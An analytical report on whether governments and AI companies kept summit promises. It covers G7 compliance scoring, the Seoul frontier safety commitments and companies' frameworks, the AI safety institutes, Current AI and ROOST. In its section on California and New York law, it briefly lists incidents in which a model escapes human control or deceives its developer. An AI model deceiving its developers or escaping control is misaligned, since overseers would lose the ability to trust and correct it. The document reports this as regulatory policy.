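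By comparison, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material legally obliges its members to inform the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) of the laws they have passed to carry it out. Only a small portion did so, according to Kees Nederlof, a retired Dutch ambassador who contributed to the 2018 report. He added that the agency was reluctant to release information about who had complied.

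So governments wrote reports that no law required because other leaders would be waiting for them, but largely ignored a binding duty when hardly anyone could see whether they met it. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the convention had about three times as many members and the summit countries were hand-picked. Still, it suggests that an audience and a set date matter more than legal force for the AI summits.

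The pressure faded when the series ended. Laura Holgate, who had led the American preparations, wrote in the 2018 report that working-level officials "often seem to have forgotten about the pledges their leaders made". The United States had hoped that governments would keep bringing specific promises to the IAEA's ministerial meetings, but most did not.

Some changes lasted anyway. At least eight participating countries got rid of their weapons-usable nuclear material during the series, and uranium that has left a country does not come back when officials lose interest. Promises that can be completed are therefore safer than ones that need permanent attention, especially in a series with no secretariat.

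### How the G7 Research Group keeps score

Since 1996 the G7 Research Group, a network of academics and students based at the University of Toronto, has published annual reports on whether G7 members kept their summit promises. Its volunteers use public information and do not need the governments to cooperate.

The analysts first pick promises out of the summit texts. *Compliance with G8 Commitments* (Juricevic 2000) requires a commitment to be discrete, specific, public and collectively agreed, and to point to some future action. The analysts then choose a sample that represents the summit's priorities. For the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, they assessed 20 of the 148 commitments.

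The analysts score each of the seven countries and the EU on each commitment: +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite of what was promised. They average the scores and convert the result to a percentage by adding 1, dividing by 2 and multiplying by 100.

The G7 leaders promised to sustain investment in programmes that help small businesses adopt AI. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* by van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026) scores six members +1 on this promise, and Japan and the United States 0. The average across the eight members is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75, which converts to (0.75 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.875, rounded in the report to 88 percent.

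The conversion makes compliance look better than it is. A promise would score 50 percent if every member had started work on it and none had finished, or if four members had fully complied and the other four had done nothing.

| G7 summit | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| 2020, held online | 96% |
| 2021, Cornwall | 90% |
| 2022, Elmau | 90% |
| 2023, Hiroshima | 96% |
| 2024, Apulia | 92% |
| 2025, Kananaskis | 80% |

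The 2020 figure comes from the G7 Research Group's report on the Apulia summit, and the rest come from van Nieuwstadt and Goheen. The fall in 2025 may mean that governments tried less hard, or only that the analysts chose harder promises that year.

*G7 AI Governance* (Kirton 2025) reported average compliance of 92 percent with AI commitments since 2018, against 78 percent for all subjects in the G7's history. It concluded that governments do at home what their leaders promise together. Four assessments are weak support for that conclusion, since the leaders made 57 AI commitments between 2018 and 2024. *G7 France*, a volume on the 2026 summit in Evian, reports that members averaged 74 percent on 22 assessed commitments across digital technology, AI and quantum computing combined, slightly below the overall average.

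The individual scores are more revealing than the averages. In 2025 four commitments scored 100 percent:

- "taking actions that support biological diversity and restore nature"
- promoting investment in quantum technology
- enhancing border management
- continuing to work with poorer countries on infrastructure

It is hard to see how a G7 government could fail any of these promises, since some nature restoration, for example, will always be under way somewhere in Germany. The lowest score, 31 percent, went to a promise to develop a roadmap for critical minerals markets, with criteria for a minimum standard. It was one of the few promises in the sample to produce a specific document with specified contents.

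The same thing happened with AI in 2019, when leaders promised to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI" and to share research results, and scored 100 percent. Anyone who used these figures to decide how to write promises would make them as vague as possible.

The scores are still useful because they show that outsiders can follow up a summit every year without the governments' permission. But nobody can check a promise that has no measure, and some bodies collect data without checking promises at all. When the G7 Research Group codes commitments, it separates requests for an international organisation to monitor an issue from monitoring of whether governments carried out the commitment. The observatory on AI and energy planned in the Paris statement would monitor an issue, so it could publish excellent data on electricity use for years without showing whether any signatory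 had kept a promise.

### Were the promises too easy?

The problem with high compliance scores is an old one. In the early 1990s, scholars including Abram and Antonia Chayes noticed that states generally obey their treaties even though they are rarely punished for breaking them. They attributed most failures to ambiguous rules, limited means and events outside a government's control. If they were right, clearer rules, practical help and more openness would improve compliance, and threats would make little difference.

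Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the finding but rejected the conclusion. They told a story about a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed the school orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras rehearse 75 percent less than before, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts the mistakes, finds equally few in both, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But she has not asked what the orchestras were playing, and a badly rehearsed orchestra can still make few mistakes if it plays easier music.

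Governments also choose what to promise. They seldom spend months negotiating a promise they expect to break, so a high compliance rate may only show that they chose easy ones. The authors therefore wanted to know a treaty's "depth of cooperation", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

In their model, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without a treaty. Each country gains if both cut tariffs, but gains even more if it cheats while the other keeps its word. A treaty holds only if a country that cheats loses at least as much from retaliation as it gained. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty.

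In the authors' example, two periods of retaliation are enough to protect a cut of 5 percent. Even the threat of retaliating forever cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on their assumptions, but the pattern explains why shallow agreements can do without enforcement and deeper ones may need it.

Their best real case is oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged three to thirty times the limit. Governments then agreed to require separate tanks for ballast water. Tankers without the right certificate could be detained in port, which cost the operator around $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect.

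Downs and colleagues credit the threat of detention. The change of measure surely helped too, because an inspector at the dock can see whether a ship has the right tanks but not what it did at sea last week. The tankers had both a better measure and a real penalty, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

The objection clearly applies to the G7 promises that scored 100 percent, and to some of the nuclear ones. The UK's promise to ratify a treaty was easy to keep because it had already done so. The objection applies much less to Ukraine, which gave up a stock of bomb material on a deadline. The agreement included no penalty, but Ukraine got money and technical help, which is roughly what the Chayeses would have recommended.

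Downs and his colleagues conceded that any estimate of what states would have done without an agreement is crude. They accepted that some arms agreements had made deep cuts without enforcement provisions, though the collapse of the Soviet Union makes those cases hard to interpret. They also agreed that new technology, prices and ideas had done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

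Precise promises also make it easier to spot the easy ones. Anyone can look up when Chile shipped its uranium and compare that date with the summit's, but "strengthening cooperation" has no starting point to check. Juricevic's coding manual from 2000 already includes a score for ambition, based partly on whether a promise changes the status quo. Phrases like "we will continue to" count as keeping things as they are.

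AI summit hosts could borrow that idea by asking each owner to state what it is already doing when it makes a promise. In the invented example, 48 reports out of 48 would be no achievement if the twelve ministries had already been exchanging quarterly reports for years.

Checkable promises are often kept, but the record does not prove that making them checkable is the reason. Nobody could calculate a figure for the 2010 communiqué to compare with the 80 percent for the nuclear house gifts. Precision clearly did let a few researchers with public documents find out, in under two years, which governments had done what they said.

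### What broad declarations are good for

Vague declarations can still be useful. Abbott and Snidal pointed out in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) that governments, companies and activists often prefer softer commitments, and that these have advantages. When states disagree about the rules and guard their independence, a vague text may be the only kind they can agree on.

A vague or non-binding text can also lead to a more exact, binding one later. Governments adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 as a statement of aspirations. They later turned much of it into the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which is binding and more exact. The ozone agreements moved much faster. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required few specific actions of its members, and two years later many of the same governments agreed on detailed limits in Montreal.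 Once states have agreed that a problem exists and what to call it, they can negotiate numbers.

A similar process began at the AI summits, when ministers in Seoul turned Bletchley Park's general warning of catastrophic harm into a description of particular severe risks. Governments did not continue that process in the Paris statement. A declaration gives later negotiations a starting point but cannot ensure that they take place.

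The other defence of broad language is that it keeps rivals in the talks. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which committed them to almost nothing. China did not endorse the more specific ministerial statement in Seoul. It may have had other reasons, but a government that distrusts its neighbours will be slower to sign a text they could use against it. Downs and colleagues observed that agreements with many members tend to be shallow, but said they did not know whether states must sometimes choose between solving a problem and building a community.

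Leaders at the nuclear summits avoided much of that choice by doing both. All 47 countries could endorse the loose communiqué in 2010, and the 30 that wanted to promise more did so without needing anyone else's consent. In 2016 even India and China joined a gift basket whose members promised to put the intent of the IAEA's security guidance into their national rules. However, Holgate wrote that Russia later tried to undermine anything that looked like a legacy of the summits, and that some countries still resented how exclusive the summits had been.

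## Did the AI companies keep the promises they made in Seoul?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made in Seoul in May 2024, are the AI summits' closest equivalent to the "house gifts", or voluntary national pledges, of the Nuclear Security Summits. Twenty companies eventually signed and promised to publish a safety framework, and twelve had done so by December 2025. It is much harder to find out whether those twelve follow their frameworks. Four of the biggest companies have since weakened the strictest promise they made.

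### What the companies signed

*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the text, which has three outcomes and eight numbered paragraphs. Under the first outcome, companies promise to identify and manage the risks of their models. They also promise to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, and to explain what they will do if a model crosses one. Under the second, they promise to assign people and resources to this work. Under the third, they promise to tell the public how they are carrying it out and to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders help to assess the risks.

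The strictest promise is in the fourth paragraph of the Seoul commitments. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the companies' commitment "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. Taken literally, this requires a company to stop building a model it can't make safe enough, whatever its competitors are doing.

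Each company chooses its own thresholds. The companies also wrote that their approaches "may evolve in the future", provided they explain the changes publicly.

The first sixteen signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Magic, MiniMax, NVIDIA and 01.AI joined later, and the UK government's official list, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), added them on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

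Nobody defined how much a document must contain to count as a safety framework, and no government appointed a checker.

### Who published a framework, and when

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, built a Seoul Commitment Tracker and graded the sixteen original signatories on what they had published by the first day of the Paris summit. Ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled the whole commitment. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F.

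This is a stricter test than asking whether a company had a framework. Meta had published one the week before the summit, but the Midas Project still counted it among the ten. A March 2025 copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running record kept by a research non-profit, lists twelve companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. xAI had only a draft then, and released its final version in August 2025, six months late.

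Six signatories have published no framework for severe risks: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung are borderline. According to METR, IBM summarised its existing governance practices without publishing such a framework, and Samsung published one for AI that runs on its devices. Some counts therefore list six signatories without a framework and others list eight. None of the three Chinese signatories has a framework on METR's list.

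Twelve out of twenty is 60 percent, the same share that the nuclear house gifts had reached after a year. The nuclear share kept rising before the next summit, but METR still counted twelve AI companies in December 2025. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still listed Mistral and Z.ai as signatories without a framework. The Paris statement set no new deadline for companies that had missed the first one.

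### What is in the frameworks

A framework is mostly a set of if-then rules. For example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons in OpenAI's framework if it could help a novice create a known threat meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021 could. OpenAI must then have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it releases the model. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then needs safeguards while it is still developing the model.

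METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which of nine elements each of the twelve policies contained. All twelve had some safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a plan for updates. The elements closest to the most demanding Seoul commitments were less common. Nine policies had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development, but only six had all three.

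A company's safety framework can include an element but handle it weakly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Companies can score between 0 and 100 percent on each criterion, and they get less credit for writing "we may consider" than "we will". One researcher scored each group first, and two more reviewed all the scores.

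The table combines the overall scores from that study with METR's three elements.

| Company | Overall score | Thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | yes | yes | yes |
| G42 | 24% | yes | yes | yes |
| Meta | 21% | yes | yes | yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | yes | yes | yes |
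| Microsoft | 18% | yes | yes | yes |
| Amazon | 18% | yes | yes | no |
| xAI | 16% | yes | yes | no |
| NVIDIA | 16% | no | no | yes |
| Magic | 11% | yes | no | yes |
| Naver | 10% | no | yes | no |
| Cohere | 8% | no | no | no |

The two readings agree better than one might expect, since no company that lacks one of the three elements scores above 18 percent.

The scores look terrible, but they need some context. Stelling and colleagues deliberately used an aspirational standard from industries with decades of practice, so a score of 18 percent does not mean that a company broke 82 percent of what it promised in Seoul. A more useful figure is 54 percent, which is what a company would score if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion. The median is 18 percent, so most companies could triple their score without inventing anything. (One thing to know about the ranking is that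 the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, helped G42 write its framework. They disclose this.)

Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many of the thresholds depend on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. Most companies use phrases like "may consider" for big decisions such as pausing development, and it is often unclear who would decide. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. A company with a framework like this can cross its own threshold without outsiders being able to prove it.

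The AI Safety Index covers more than safety frameworks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On safety frameworks alone, the grades ran from B- for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral. Alibaba, which never signed the Seoul commitments, and Z.ai, which signed but didn't publish a framework, both got a D-, so these grades don't reliably show which companies kept their promise.

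Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the graders share its concerns. That is a good reason to be cautious about the grades, but less so about plain facts such as whether a framework exists. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can build in their own safety controls, but this doesn't explain Mistral's missing framework. Meta was releasing open models when it published its own, and a company that can't recall its models after release arguably has more need to write down how it decides to release them.

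### Publishing a framework is not the same as following it

There is very little evidence on whether companies follow their frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outsiders have done few assessments because most frameworks are recent, companies publish little about how they apply them, and no standard external audit exists. The AI Safety Index describes the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as "substantially implemented" and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. But the index could not verify what companies reported, and its entry for Anthropic explicitly rests on the company's own survey answer.

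The record on earlier voluntary pledges gives some reason for doubt. A study cited in a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that companies had kept these pledges unevenly. They did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to run a model.

Most of the known lapses involve missing documents, the only kind of lapse outsiders can easily see. xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report a model's tests and limits. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 also exceeded the thresholds for cyber capabilities in xAI's draft framework. The final framework came out a month later without those thresholds. METR still counts xAI among the companies with thresholds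 because xAI has a policy outlining ones it "may utilize".

#### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known complaint under the Seoul commitments concerns Google. The company released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without publishing any results of its safety tests. In early April the head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch that the release was "experimental". She said Google had run the tests and would publish a model card when the model launched fully. At the time of her comments, Google had already opened the model to users of the free version of its app.

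Google published the model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April, it added detailed results on dangerous capabilities. Google mentioned outside testers but did not name them, so readers could not tell whether the UK's AI Security Institute (the renamed AI Safety Institute) was among them.

On 29 August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter in which sixty British parliamentarians from several parties accused Google of breaking its promise. They included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a peer who campaigns on children's rights online. The signatories objected to Google's late publication and its silence about government testing, and asked it to commit to a timetable for future models.

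Google told Time magazine that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the ones from Seoul. It said its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous safety checks by the UK institute and others, and it named several of the outside testers. However, Google confirmed that it had shared Gemini 2.5 with the institute only after releasing it in March.

The parliamentarians' complaint about timing was sensible, but the text of the commitments gave it little support. The companies promised to assess risks before deploying a model, and Google says that it did. They also promised public transparency but set no deadline for it, so Google could argue that a report published five weeks late still kept the promise. A requirement to publish test results by the day the public can use the model would have settled the matter.

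The complaint about outside testers is stronger. Under the words "how, if at all", a company whose model no government tested must still say so, and Google said more or less nothing about the institute until the letter. Google's late answer at least showed that public pressure can extract information. But nobody had the job of ruling on the complaint, and the argument ended with each side repeating its position.

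### What changed in the frameworks

Companies have kept rewriting their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's framework between September 2023 and May 2025, then five more, starting with version 3.0 in February 2026. Some rewriting is sensible, since companies wrote the early versions for models much weaker than today's.

Many of the changes made the frameworks stricter or more complete. Google DeepMind added risks from manipulation and misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend). It also extended its framework to models used inside the company. Anthropic now has outsiders check whether it follows its procedures. Meta described its threat scenarios in more detail and promised to publish a specification of how each frontier model should behave.

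According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause unilaterally with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI can adjust its requirements if a competitor behaves differently. One of the index's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

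A serious argument supports these conditions. If only the careful companies stop, the less careful ones take the lead, and the world may be no safer. In the framework it published just before the Paris summit, Google had already written that some measures help society only if the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them.

But the Seoul commitments were supposed to solve this problem by having the leading companies make the same promise together. The promise not to develop or deploy has no exception for when a competitor carries on. A company could reply that the text allows its approach to evolve, but that clause covers how a company keeps risks below its thresholds, and it is hard to see how it could also cover going ahead with risks above them. The new conditions therefore look like a departure from what the companies signed, though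 no company has announced using one to release a model it considered too dangerous.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said they would support the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. Their support depends on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that others can verify, and no company has promised to stop first.

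Stelling and colleagues complained that outsiders can't easily tell a legitimate adaptation from a weaker promise unless companies log their changes and explain them. The companies had agreed in Seoul to explain such changes publicly.

### How a voluntary framework became a legal duty

The UK, which co-hosted the summit, had not turned the pledge into law by the middle of 2025. Ritchie and colleagues recount that the government elected in 2024 had promised to regulate the most powerful AI but had not yet done so. The European Union, California and New York acted before the UK did.

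The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. A developer can show that it meets them by signing the voluntary Code of Practice, and signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. The code is stricter than the Seoul text about what a framework must contain. For each risk, a company must define measurable tiers based on what its models can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

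Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed the code, and xAI has signed its chapter on safety and security. Mistral never published the framework it promised in Seoul. It would now have to give one to the AI Office for any model that poses systemic risks, but the public might still never see it. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

California's SB 53 covers publication by requiring large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, including an account of how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although it remains legally unclear what counts as one. The threat of fines gives companies' lawyers a good reason to write loose frameworks.

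California and New York also require companies to tell the authorities when something goes wrong. Both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to or theft of a model's weights that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually occurred
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

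California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, and New York gives them 72 hours. Both states cut this to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code sets a limit of 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

These rules require companies to report serious incidents to an outside body, which the voluntary system had not reliably led them to do. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it had no written policy requiring such reports. The laws also penalize companies that fail to comply, which the Seoul text did not. They still leave a lot to the companies, especially in California, where the developer largely decides what its framework commits it to.

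### How much of this did the summit cause?

Safety frameworks predate the summit. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records that three of the sixteen original signatories already had detailed policies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The three companies would almost certainly have kept these policies without a summit.

The other nine companies had all published a framework by March 2025, a month after the deadline, and METR had no new names to add nine months later. If companies had been adopting frameworks at their own pace, some would probably have published theirs in the summer or autumn. The EU's Code of Practice, which was being drafted around the same time, gave companies another reason to write one. But that reason grew stronger over 2025 as the EU's rules took effect, while the number of frameworks did not change.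 The deadline set in Seoul better explains the timing.

The later policies are less thorough, though. In the scores from Stelling and colleagues, the three companies with earlier policies average 29 percent, and the nine with later ones average 16 percent. Experience and company size may explain part of the gap, since Anthropic and OpenAI had more time to revise their policies and some of the nine companies are much smaller.

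The summit's influence on the laws is harder to trace. It cannot have caused the AI Act, which EU governments gave final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day the companies signed in Seoul. But the summit probably made later rules easier to write and defend. Legislators in California could require companies to publish a framework knowing that most of the big American developers already had one, and a company could not credibly have claimed that it was impossible.

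Companies had done worse on a promise from the earlier summit at Bletchley Park, where four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the UK's institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Unlike the Seoul promise, this one had no deadline. But a company also gives up much less by publishing a document than by handing over an unreleased model, so the deadline explains only part of the better result in Seoul.

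## What became of the institutes, funds and coalitions launched at the summits?

Most of the organisations that started with money and staff are still operating. The British and American AI safety institutes still exist under new names, and their international network published its first joint guidance in July 2026. A small online safety non-profit launched in Paris has released working software. A much larger fund for public interest AI, also launched there, had only just begun spending by July 2026. The looser coalitions are harder to judge because they started without targets.

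### The institutes

The UK presented its AI Safety Institute at Bletchley Park, and the United States announced its own the same week. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) counts both among the summits' early achievements. That is a little generous, because the British institute grew out of a taskforce that Sunak's government had set up months earlier with £100 million, and the American one belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency more than a century old. Both governments would probably have built something similar without a summit, but Bletchley Park gave them a deadline for announcing it.

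Both institutes soon got new names and instructions. In February 2025, days after declining to sign the Paris statement, the UK government renamed its body the AI Security Institute. It told the institute to focus on dangers such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, not on bias or free speech. In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It still evaluates models for national security risks, but Lutnick also wanted it to protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation.

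The British change was smaller than the new name suggests. The severe risks that ministers had described in Seoul were models that escape human control and weapons, and "security" covers both. The American change was bigger, because a body that was supposed to help governments agree on safety now also defends American industry against other countries' rules.

Other governments followed. Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute* records that Canada announced an institute in April 2024 and founded it that November, with C$50 million over five years. France created its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) on 31 January 2025, ten days before its own summit opened. Hosting a summit seems to have given France, like the UK, a reason to have an institute ready. The EU is represented by its AI Office, which is more secure than any of these institutes because it has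 legal duties under the AI Act.

### The network of institutes

The network of AI safety institutes that leaders had hoped for in Seoul began six months later, in November 2024. Its founding text, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), set out four priority areas, including research and testing. The members planned to share their most relevant research results "as appropriate". The first nuclear summit's communiqué contained the same escape clause, which made it impossible to follow up country by country.

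The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Kenya joined without having signed the leaders' text in Seoul, while Germany and Italy, which did sign it, have no separate seats. China is not a member, and neither are India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, the summit hosts for 2026, 2027 and 2028. Velasco and colleagues had recommended regular contact between the summits and the network. When the host was a member, as France was, its own officials could provide that contact, but the newer hosts have to arrange it.

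In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members confirmed the change at a meeting in San Diego, alongside the research conference NeurIPS, and made the UK coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new name to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The trade publication MLex focused on the dropped word in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

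The official explanation is unconvincing, since AI developing quickly is no reason to stop calling the work safety. More likely, the members dropped the word because the British and American members had already removed it from their own names, and "measurement" was a term everyone could accept. If so, the change helped keep the United States as a member, and it was still listed in July 2026. That seems worthwhile for a technical body, because several of the companies whose models the other institutes most want to test are based in the US.

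#### Testing models together

The institutes have run joint tests, largely to work out how such tests should be done. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, in November 2024, on an open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The test covered academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether the model invented facts not in a text it was given.

Singapore's institute led the second exercise in early 2025. Participants put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two open models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, to see whether the models' safeguards worked outside English. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The reliability of the AI model used to grade the responses also varied, and human reviewers sometimes disagreed with it. A third exercise, on AI agents that carry out tasks with little supervision,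 focused much more on testing methods than on scores.

Governments can't compare results without this. Two institutes can ask a model the same questions and report different scores because one let the model reason for longer or marked its answers more strictly. A government that wanted a common risk threshold, as ministers did in Seoul, would first need to know that a model that exceeded the threshold when tested in London would also exceed it in Tokyo.

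The network's first best practice guidance deals with this problem. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced it in July 2026, when the members met in Seoul alongside a machine learning conference. The guidance is for third-party evaluators, meaning outsiders who test a company's models. It explains how to define a test's purpose, choose suitable benchmarks, and keep the settings and scoring comparable. It also covers elicitation, which means working at a test until the model performs as well as it can, so that evaluators do not mistake a capable model for a weak one. The last part covers keeping logs and finding bugs.

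Individual members published essays on related questions. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should disclose as much as possible about their methods but withhold details that could help someone misuse a model, such as test questions on chemical or biological weapons. INESIA advised evaluators with little time or money to ask first what decision a test will inform and which results would change it.

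Twenty months is a long time to produce a first guidance document, although AI testing is a young field and ten governments had to agree. Still, the document is a concrete result with a clear audience. Shared testing methods are also one part of the standard audit that companies' safety frameworks still lack. But guidance doesn't give evaluators access to models. The institutes still depend on the companies' cooperation or on their own national laws for access.

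### Current AI: $400 million and a slow start

Current AI, the foundation for public interest AI, started in Paris with $400 million. France contributed €100 million, about a quarter, and the other backers included the Ford and MacArthur foundations. Fortune (2025) reported that eight other countries, including Germany, Kenya and Switzerland, supported Current AI. In its launch press release, Current AI (2025) described these governments as having pledged to advance inclusive AI development, which does not necessarily mean they gave money.

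The founders planned to open up useful datasets in fields such as health, pay for open-source tools, and give grants for audits of AI models and datasets. They argued that AI could either concentrate power in a few companies or spread it through open models, and that public money might influence which happened. Martin Tisné, who led the launch, told Fortune that countries other than the US and China were "more in the same boat" than they thought.

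Seventeen months later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* that the foundation had "just started spending". Commitments stood at more than $400 million, barely changed since the launch. Current AI's chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, who previously ran AI strategy at Mozilla, stressed that the backers do not expect a return. She compares the goal to the World Wide Web, free and available to anyone.

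The foundation has shown at least two prototypes:

- **Alpha Chat** is an experimental open-source chatbot that runs on Apertus, a Swiss language model. According to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*, it belongs to a 12-month sprint to assemble an easy-to-use AI product entirely from open-source parts. EPFL, a federal university in Lausanne, helped to build Apertus.
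- **An offline AI device**, developed with the Indian government's language programme Bhashini, answers spoken questions without an internet connection. Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI* says it supports more than 22 languages.

The device better illustrates what public money could add, because a farmer who speaks no English and has a poor connection is not an obvious customer for a company selling subscriptions. But the device was a prototype shown on a stage, still far from a product that people in villages could use. Neither project comes close to explaining what the $400 million is for.

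Unlike most summit outputs, Current AI has a numerical target with a deadline. At the launch, the MacArthur Foundation wrote that the partnership aimed to raise $2.5 billion over five years, which puts the deadline in early 2030. By July 2026, 28 percent of that time had passed and Current AI had 16 percent of the money, nearly all of it from the first day. To reach the target, it would need another $2.1 billion in 43 months, or almost $50 million a month.

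The wording of the target may also have loosened. Stanciuc and EPFL both write that Current AI is trying to "mobilise" $2.5 billion, whereas the MacArthur Foundation wrote "raise". Money mobilised can include what other organisations spend alongside Current AI, as well as what is in its own accounts, so an outsider would have trouble telling whether it had met its target. The change may just reflect how journalists and press officers write, but Current AI could easily clear this up.

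### ROOST: less money, more to show

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit that gives away software for moderating online platforms, particularly for child safety. Large platforms build such software themselves, but small ones often can't afford to buy it. ROOST's starting funds were about one fourteenth of Current AI's. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer* put them at $27 million, from Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and others, while ROOST itself gives $28 million. Bloomberg Government's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025) adds that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was a founding partner.

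It has two main tools. Osprey checks for suspicious behaviour, such as many accounts acting together, using rules that each platform writes. Coop sends content flagged by people or software to a human reviewer with the necessary context, and records the decision. Coop can also report child sexual abuse material directly to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports.

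Discord donated Osprey to ROOST, and ROOST acquired Coop from a company called Cove (François 2025, *ROOST in Review*). Starting from existing tools saved ROOST a great deal of time. It announced both tools in July 2025, five months after the summit, and opened Osprey's code later that year. It released a first version of Coop in February 2026 and version 1.0 in June.

ROOST's *Safety for Everyone* lists Bluesky, Discord and Matrix as users of Osprey, which ROOST says processes more than 50 million events a day. In ROOST's *Coop 1.0*, one unnamed adopter with tens of millions of users estimates that it cut its yearly spending on safety tools by about 95 percent. Kyodo, a messaging platform, says Coop has caught threats that the platform had previously missed.

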